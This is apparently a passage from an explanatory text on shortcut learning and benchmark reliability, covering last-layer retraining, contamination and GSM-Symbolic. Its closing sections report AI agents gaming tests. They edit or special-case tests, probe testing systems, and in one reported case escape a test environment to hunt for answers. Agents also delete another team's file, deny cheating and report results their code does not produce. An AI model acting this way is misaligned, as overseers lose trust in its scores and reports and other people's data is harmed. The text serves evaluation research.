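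The last layer of such a network computes a weighted combination of the features from the earlier layers. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers and fitted a new last layer to a small set of other images, with equal numbers from each of the four groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, about as high as with worst-group training, and average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

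A model can therefore represent the right feature and still base its answers on the wrong one. A low score on a specific set shows that a condition has too little effect on the model's answers, but the model may already contain the information needed to apply it. If so, a little retraining can be enough to fix the problem.

The Waterbirds networks had already trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs, so they may have learned about birds from those. Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results without such pretraining, using images with an easy shortcut in the top half and the intended feature in the bottom half. Even when a network scored 0% on its worst group, the researchers could often recover the intended feature from its internal representation. The hardest case was telling cars from trucks when a handwritten digit in the top half predicted the label perfectly.

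Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the balance of the original training data and the retraining data separately. Retraining the last layer gave significant gains only when the groups were better balanced in the retraining data than in the original data. Some researchers had previously reported gains even when the new data were as unbalanced as the old. The benefit comes mainly from the larger share of cases where the shortcut fails, as it does with a tailored training set.

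Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, repeated the procedure on Waterbirds and on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the photographs of benign lesions showed a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the photographs of malignant lesions did. To create the missing group, they added patches to images of malignant lesions. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

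| Images | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 99.6 | 95.6 |
| Landbird on water | 86.5 | 91.3 |
| Waterbird on land | 72.9 | 92.6 |
| Waterbird on water | 96.5 | 95.1 |
| Benign, with patch | 100 | 95.8 |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Malignant, with added patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |

Retraining can raise or lower average accuracy on Waterbirds, depending on the mix of test images. Le and colleagues used a test set in which each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, and average accuracy rose from 91.2% to 93.5%. Weighting the same group scores by the training mix instead gives a fall from 98.1% to 95.3%, because the background is a useful clue in that mix.

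The skin results are harder to interpret. After retraining, the network detected more of the malignant lesions without a patch, but it also misjudged more of the benign ones, so part of the gain may come from answering "malignant" more often. Before retraining, adding patches to images of malignant lesions barely changed how many the network detected, although it should have missed more if it treated patches as a sign of a benign lesion. After retraining, it detected a much larger share of malignant lesions with a patch than without. The added patches may look different from real ones, in which case the new last layer could have learned to treat them as a sign of cancer.

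Le and colleagues also mapped which parts of each image affected the retrained network and concluded that it still responded to patches in some images. They acknowledge that such maps may be inaccurate. Whether or not the maps are accurate, a higher worst-group score did not show that the network had stopped using the patches.

### Repairs that leave the model unchanged

Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, used Waterbirds to study classifiers that return a set of possible answers instead of one. They chose a threshold so that the set should include the right answer 90% of the time. In one setting, the sets included it for 89% of all images but for only 51% of waterbirds on land. A separate threshold for each group closed most of this gap without retraining.

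With only two possible labels, a classifier with separate thresholds can reach the target by returning both labels more often. This is safer than confidently calling a waterbird a landbird, but the classifier's scores still depend on the background. Retraining can reduce that dependence. In one network, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 51.0% to 81.2%.

Another approach is to remove a known shortcut from the input. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, do this as follows:

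1. Name the shortcut and list the values it can take.
2. Write a version of the input for each value and keep everything else the same. A simple program or another language model can do this.
3. Run the model on every version.
4. Average the probabilities that it gives.

In one of their tasks, a language model judges whether a solution to a maths problem is correct after the user has given an opinion on it. Suppose the model gives a 0.9 probability that the solution is correct if the user calls it correct, 0.3 if the user calls it incorrect, and 0.6 if the user is unsure. The average of the three is 0.6, whichever opinion the user actually gave.

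Matton and colleagues fine-tuned six language models, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, on data with a strong shortcut. The shortcut was the user's opinion in the maths task and the person's gender in the other task, which was to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies. The researchers reversed the link between shortcut and label in the test data. The table gives the mean AUROC in per cent, where guessing would score 50. The edited results come from a version of the method that chooses between equal weights and weights based on the probability the model assigns to each text.

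| Task and training | Original input | Averaged over edits | Model fine-tuned on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, fine-tuned on all the text | 6.2 | 72.5 | 68.8 |
| Maths, fine-tuned on labels only | 7.7 | 67.6 | 79.1 |
| Occupation, fine-tuned on all the text | 27.1 | 93.0 | 93.8 |
| Occupation, fine-tuned on labels only | 37.8 | 94.5 | 94.5 |

Averaging removes the shortcut but cannot give the model an ability it lacks. Without fine-tuning, it raised the models' AUROC on the maths task from 11.3% to 60.9%, still not far above guessing. The method also requires someone to know the shortcut, and it works only for features that should have no effect on the answer. Averaging over income would ruin the income-only loan model, because income is one of the lender's real conditions.

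### Why a specific set stops being evidence

As the inoculation results suggested, a model trained on cases like those in a specific set may do well on that set by learning a new shortcut. The set is then an ordinary held-out test for the new training data, so a good score on it doesn't show whether the model learned the intended rule or something else those cases share, such as their sentence patterns or range of numbers.

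Steging and colleagues reused their specific sets after training on cases of the same kind. Reusing the sets matters less in their experiment than it would with sentences, because the specific sets draw on all combinations of an issue's factors, and the general set covers cases that fail several issues. A set of sentences contains only a few of the ways to express a condition.

Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, showed that a higher score after retraining can be misleading. They retrained a BERT inference model on sentences with "more than" and "less than", and tested it on sentences from different templates. After about 10,000 examples, it seemed to have learned the comparison. They then trained it on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on numbers from 60 to 79 or 200 to 299. Its accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples. Inoculation alone would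 have suggested that the original training data was at fault, but Rozen and colleagues suspect that the model mostly memorised pairs of numbers.

They also trained the model on pairs such as "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". It generalized well to new verbs, but less well from simple sentences to complex ones. Testing only on new vocabulary would have missed this weakness, just as testing only on new templates missed the problem with numbers.

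Developers can also accidentally train a large language model on reworded test questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, fine-tuned models on questions that matched benchmark questions in content but not in wording. Accuracy on other questions from the same benchmark rose by up to 22 percentage points, but most of the gains did not carry over to similar benchmarks.

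Developers who write training examples from a model's failures can easily copy test questions by accident. *The Resolution Blind Spot* (2026) describes a language model that did badly on 39 of 176 validation questions. After training on 231 examples written to correct these failures, the new version beat the old one 22 to 9 on the 39 questions, although the two performed about equally overall. An audit then found that 20 validation questions closely resembled the new training examples, and three of those were exact copies.

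An improved model won 69% of the decisive comparisons with the original on 144 new questions from other fields, compared with 75% on the contaminated questions. The paper attributes the 6-point difference to contamination. But the 75% comes from only 32 comparisons, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### New templates, held-back conditions and a fresh author

Suppose the bank retrains its complaint classifier on letters that mention a refund but aren't complaints. The tester can still use the old shortcut-breaking set to check that the training had some effect. To find out whether the model now classifies letters by their content, the tester needs letters whose sentence patterns, length and subject differ from those in the new training data. If the model does well on the old set but not on these letters, it has probably learned the patterns of the added examples, as BERT did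 with passives after training on HANS templates.

The tester can also leave one suspected shortcut out of the tailored training set. For example, if the bank suspects that the model also relies on the word "disappointed", the tester can use letters that check for this only in testing. If the model's score on those letters improves after retraining, that would suggest it relies more on content in general. If the score stays the same, the bank has probably fixed only the shortcut it trained on, and should expect shortcuts it hasn't thought of to remain.

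When a rule is written down, developers will usually want every condition in the training data. They can hold back part of a condition's range instead of the whole condition, as Rozen and colleagues did with numbers. For the council's insulation grant, they could leave out households that earn between £33,000 and £36,000, then test the model on such households with and without children.

A new author helps because people have habits of phrasing that a model can learn. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, trained BERT on school-level science questions and tested it on questions by people who had written none of the training data. In five tests, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on randomly selected test sets of the same size. On MNLI, which has far more examples and authors, accuracy on new authors' examples was at most about 5 points lower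 and sometimes higher.

The new authors might have written harder questions. Geva and colleagues tested this kind of explanation by moving some of each prolific author's questions into the training data. On two of the three datasets, accuracy on that author's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points, so difficulty could not explain the low scores. They recommend that different people write the training and test examples. For a legal rule, the second author should also work out the answers from the law itself, because reusing the first author's model would repeat any mistakes in it.

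Even a test set that never enters the training data becomes less reliable if developers keep using it to choose between models. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists this repeated use as one way that information about a test can reach a model. Suppose developers retrain a model ten times and every version has a true accuracy of 90%. On a specific set of 200 cases, the best of the ten will score about 93% on average if their errors are unrelated. Developers can avoid this inflation by choosing a version with one specific set and scoring it once on another. If the model fails and they retrain it using what they learned, they need a new set for the next final test.

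## Large language models and agents

The welfare networks had one task, a written rule and training data that the researchers had generated themselves. A large language model, by contrast, solves equations, drafts letters and writes software, so no single rule covers everything it should do. Its developers train it on much of the public internet, so the training data may include a public benchmark's questions and answers, and they rarely publish exactly what they used.

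Testers usually take a public benchmark as the general test set and make the specific set by altering its questions. A model that has learned how to solve a problem should also solve a copy with different numbers. If it does worse on the copies, it may have relied on a shortcut in the originals or remembered their answers. Remembered answers raise the general score, so a gap can appear even if the model solves the copies as well as any other model of its size.

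### Arithmetic problems with new numbers

GSM8K is a benchmark of school arithmetic problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of its test problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled each template in 50 ways to make 5,000 altered problems, then tested 25 models on them. Each model saw eight worked examples before every problem.

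Another test set, GSM-NoOp, contains problems with an added remark that should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The table gives accuracies in per cent for some of the models.

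| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant remark added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 | 10.1 |
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 11.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

With new names and numbers, some small models lost more than ten points, but GPT-4o lost almost nothing and o1-mini did slightly better. The irrelevant remarks lowered scores much more. Mirzadeh and colleagues added them to the altered problems, so their effect is measured against the second column. Phi-3-mini lost 63 points, GPT-4o 32 and o1-preview 15. Most models did no better after seeing eight solved versions of the same problem without the remark. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were reproducing steps from similar problems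 in their training data rather than reasoning.

They also made the problems longer by adding one or two clauses that do affect the answer. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 68.1% with one extra clause and to 41.8% with two. o1-preview scored 95.4% and 94.0%, slightly higher than without the extra clauses. A drop on this test is weak evidence of a shortcut, because longer problems have more steps that can go wrong. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time will solve 89% of four-step problems and 78% of eight-step ones.

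### How much of the drop was chance

ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* objected that much of the drop in scores when the problems were given new names and numbers could be chance. Each model's score on the original problems is uncertain because there were only 100 of them. For example, Phi-3.5-mini scored 88% on the originals and 82.1% on the altered problems. The 95% interval for 88 right answers out of 100 runs from 80% to 93%, which includes the lower score.

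When the critics tested each of the 25 models separately, only three did significantly worse on the altered problems, and one did significantly better. Tests on groups of seven models gave weak evidence of a general decline. But every model did significantly worse on problems with irrelevant remarks.

Two of the four significant differences may come from a mistake in the published results. Gemma 7B and its instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow instructions, have the same score (25.6%) and standard deviation on the altered problems, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. The two versions of Llama 3 8B also have the same score on the altered problems (74.6%), although they scored 61% and 74% on the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues may have entered one version's results for both versions of each model. If so, Gemma 7B's loss of 24 points and Llama 3 8B's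 gain of 14 may not be real.

The altered problems also have larger numbers. One original problem involves 62 toys, but its template draws the total from the range 100 to 500. ICLR Blogposts estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would do all the arithmetic in this problem correctly 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original. If other templates are similar, arithmetic errors on larger numbers could explain most of the 5.9 points this model lost.

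Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models and accounted for the template that each original problem shares with its 50 copies. Accuracy changed significantly for eight models, where chance alone would produce about one such change. After they corrected for the larger numbers, four of these changes were no longer significant.

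The remaining failures had different causes. Phi-2 did as well on the altered problems as on the originals when it wrote a short program to do the arithmetic, so without the program it had probably set the problems up correctly but miscalculated. Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for the failures of Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B except that these models had learned patterns from their training data.

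Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that a model that understands a problem should solve every version in which only the names differ. Gemma 2 9B solved some versions and failed others. This consistency test, like the one used with contrast sets, shows that the model's answers depended on details that should not matter. But a model can be inconsistent without doing worse on the altered problems overall, so inconsistency doesn't show that the original scores were too high.

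### Irrelevant remarks and newer models

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released GSM-NoOp, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new remarks for 945 altered problems. At first, the drop in accuracy was close to the one reported in 2024.

Many of the remarks, however, were arguably relevant. In one problem, a review changed three of a basketball player's baskets from three-pointers to two-pointers, which could well change his total. GPT-5.5 checked all 945 remarks and judged only 117 irrelevant. On those 117 problems, the models' scores fell by 0 to 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no loss.

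This result rules out a 30-point drop but not a small one, because at 95% accuracy, a score on 117 problems has a margin of error of about four points.

The check may also have removed some of the evidence. GPT-5.5 rejected a remark that the same bags held 8 kg last season, which a careful reader would probably ignore. If language models tend to mistake such remarks for relevant ones, one that screens the problems will reject the cases that other models get wrong. Claude Opus also checked the remarks and kept 36% of them, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5. The losses were still indistinguishable from zero, which makes this explanation less likely. Testers could check this explanation by giving the rejected problems to people. If people also changed their calculations, the remarks were ambiguous.

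On the available evidence, strong models show no measurable gap on either kind of altered problem. GPT-4o had none in 2024 on problems with new names and numbers, and Claude Opus 4.6 has none on problems with clearly irrelevant remarks.

### Benchmarks that are already online

In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) checked how much of 12 multiple-choice benchmarks is online. Test questions that are online may also be in models' training data, a problem called contamination. Their tool searches Google for a question with its answer, and GPT-5 judges whether the results contain the item nearly word for word. The tool found 47% of TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, online. Models tended to score higher on items that were online.

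The true share is probably higher, because the tool found only a little over half of the items that people found by searching by hand. When the tool did flag an item, they agreed 86% of the time. However, a copy online does not prove that a particular model trained on it. A model could also score higher on copied items without remembering them, since those items may be easier than the rest.

### Answering without the question

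Language models can often pick the right option in a multiple-choice test without seeing the question. Many researchers take this as a sign that the benchmark contains shortcuts, but Balepur and colleagues argue that it depends on how the model chooses. In their example, the options are a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might rely on a shallow cue and choose the soda can because it is the only drink. It might also infer from the options that the question is probably about recycling, and then answer that question correctly.

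To tell these cases apart, BenchMarker gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only the options and had them choose an answer and guess the question. Another model then judged whether the guess matched the real question. BenchMarker reports a shortcut only if the answer is right and the guess is wrong. By this standard, 21% of the questions in one benchmark had a shortcut. The best judge agreed with people on 82% of items, compared with 64% for a judge that never reported a shortcut.

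Neither outcome is conclusive. A model trained on the benchmark might recall the question from its options, and BenchMarker's shortcut test would classify this as harmless. A wrong guess doesn't prove that the model used a shallow cue, because its written reasoning may not reflect how it reached the answer.

A model that can answer without the question may still use the question when given it, as in Srikanth and Rudinger's tests of language inference. A tester could check by keeping the options and changing the question, for example to ask which item reduces wear in an engine. The right answer would then be motor oil, but a model that picked the only drink would still choose the soda can.

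Attempts to remove shortcuts can add new faults. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the benchmark MMLU, includes extra wrong options written by a language model. Models score lower on it, but Balepur and colleagues found that some of the added options are implausible and that some questions now have more than one right answer, so a model can lose a point for a correct choice.

### Changing the options or the sentence pattern

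Testers can also alter medical exam questions by replacing the correct option with "none of the other answers", which becomes the new right answer, and leaving the rest of the question unchanged. A model that works out the diagnosis and finds it missing should choose the new option, while a model that picks whichever listed diagnosis best fits the symptoms will choose a wrong one.

A drop on this test may also come from the phrase "none of the above" itself, which the education rubric that Balepur and colleagues use advises against because it can mislead test-takers. A matched set can control for this by replacing a wrong option with the phrase, so the original answer stays correct. Suppose a model scores 90% on the original questions, 86% when the phrase replaces a wrong option and 70% when it replaces the right one. The phrase could then account for about 4 of the 20 points lost, and the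 missing answer for the other 16.

A doctor should also check that none of the remaining options is defensible, since the second-best option may become reasonable once the best one is gone. The test should mix both kinds of question so that always choosing the new phrase does not earn a perfect score.

Models may also associate a sentence pattern with a subject. For example, nearly all the medical questions in the training data might begin with "What is the most likely cause of", and nearly all the legal ones with "Under what circumstances may". A model could then use the opening words to decide what kind of answer to give, and it would seldom be wrong on ordinary questions. A tester can check for this by asking medical questions in the legal pattern and legal questions in the medical one, without changing their meaning. If people find the reworded questions just as clear but the model does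 worse on them, it probably relies on the pattern.

Researchers can also plant a shortcut to see whether a model picks it up. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied COCONUT, a method that replaces a model's written reasoning with internal vectors that people cannot read. They altered multiple-choice questions so that certain options were correct more often than others, and found that models trained with COCONUT consistently used such shortcuts.

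### Coding tasks that no honest solution can pass

An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. A program often checks the result, and an agent may pass the check without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking or cheating, whether or not there is intent to deceive. They cannot detect it from the pass rate on ordinary tasks, because a genuine solution passes the same check.

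*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) solved this problem by making the tests contradict the instructions. In one task, the agent writes a function that counts certain whole numbers in a range. The correct count for one range is 2, but the altered test requires 3. An agent that follows the instructions will fail this test, so the ideal score is 0%, and any pass suggests a shortcut.

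Zhong and colleagues altered the tests for 103 programming puzzles from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and 349 repairs to real software from another, SWE-bench. Each task has two versions. The "one-off" version changes the expected result of a single test, and the "conflicting" version adds a test that contradicts an existing one. For the software repairs, they checked that both the known correct repair and the unrepaired program failed the altered tests. They told the agents not to change the tests, and to stop and explain the problem if they found a faulty one.

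GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off software repairs and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. Some agents edited the tests despite the instructions. Others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the result it required.

The setting had a large effect on these rates:

- **Instructions:** On the conflicting puzzles, GPT-5 passed 92% under looser instructions and 1% under the strictest. OpenAI's o3 still passed 33% under the strictest.
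- **A way out:** When agents could stop and ask for a person to step in, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting repairs fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.
- **Access to the tests:** Hiding the tests reduced the rate to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. When agents could read the tests but not change them, ordinary performance recovered and some of the cheating remained.

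Agents may pass these tests for different reasons. The loosest instructions told agents to follow the specification and also pass all the tests, which was impossible, so an agent that favoured the tests was arguably following instructions. This can't explain all the passes, because GPT-5 and o3 still passed more than 85% of the conflicting puzzles when the instructions no longer mentioned passing the tests. In one software task, Claude Opus 4.1 justified the behaviour required by the faulty test by saying it kept older programs working. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had misunderstood the task.

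These rates also don't measure how many passes on ordinary tasks come from cheating. An agent that takes a shortcut when no honest solution exists may solve the task properly when one does. Difficulty does not seem to drive the cheating, since agents cheated more often on the impossible versions of easier tasks.

### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Testers have to examine what agents did to find out how often they cheat on tasks they could solve honestly. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. This difference of 15.4 points is similar to a gap between scores on two test sets, except that both scores come from the same attempts. The models often cheated by looking up published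 solutions or searching the testing system for the answer.

Telling the models not to cheat helped less reliably than in ImpossibleBench. The strictest instructions lowered the average cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to. Some of the cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the testing system.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it examined in its own cybersecurity tests tried to cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear relation between a model's capability and how often it tried. ImpossibleBench had found that more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. AISI suggests that the details of training, including training meant to make models behave well, have a large effect on cheating.

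One of AISI's tasks was impossible because the testers had set it up wrongly. The model kept looking for another way to succeed and eventually tried to reach the institute's testing system from an outside service, which set off a security alert. When AISI asked models whether they had cheated, the models did not reliably admit it, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time.

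The most recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free space in storage shared by several teams and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table combines rates from Gray Swan with tracker rates reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

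| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The best current models rarely cheat in these scenarios, while others cheat in more than half of their runs. The small differences among the best models are less certain. According to Faisal, Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times. With one variant per scenario, each model had 125 runs, and 0.8% would be a single run. The 95% interval is 0.1% to 4.4% for one run in 125, and 1.7% to 9.0% for five runs (4%). These intervals overlap, and repeats of the same scenario are probably not independent, which would make the true uncertainty larger. The difference between Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8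 Flash, however, is far too large to be due to chance.

Gray Swan keeps its test cases private so that they stay out of training data. This matters more for a low cheating score than for a high one, because a model trained on the scenarios might avoid cheating in those and still cheat in new ones.

### Research agents and leaked data

Agents now carry out whole research projects, which gives them more ways to reach a good score without doing the work. InternetUA reports that in July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

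Answers can also leak by accident. Suppose an agent builds a model to predict which patients will return to hospital, but puts visits by the same patient in both the training and test data. The model can then recognise patients instead of learning what makes a return likely, and its test score will be too high.

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) give such leaks as one reason not to judge research agents by their final scores. They turned published papers into 100 research tasks, withheld the papers' conclusions and gave each task to eight combinations of a language model and agent software. They checked all 800 attempts for faults. Some faults can't be seen in the final report, such as a reported result that the agent's code does not produce or a described method that the agent never used.

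To examine so many attempts, Fei and colleagues built a judge agent that could open the code and data and run programs. They compared it with a single language model that read only the record of each attempt. On 50 attempts that experts had examined, the agent found 80.7% of the faults the experts had found, and the language model found 63.5%. The same kinds of fault appeared in all eight combinations, including those with the strongest models. Fei and colleagues attribute these faults to a general failure to check results and revise those that don't hold up.

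A tester can look for a leak by keeping some data where the agent cannot reach it. In the hospital example, the tester would set aside a random group of patients before the agent starts, then score the finished model on them. If the agent reports 91% and the model scores 74% on these patients, the reported figure is probably 17 points too high. Someone would have to read the code to find out whether the agent had put the same patients in both the training and test data, used the test data in some other way, or tried many models and kept the one that happened to score best.
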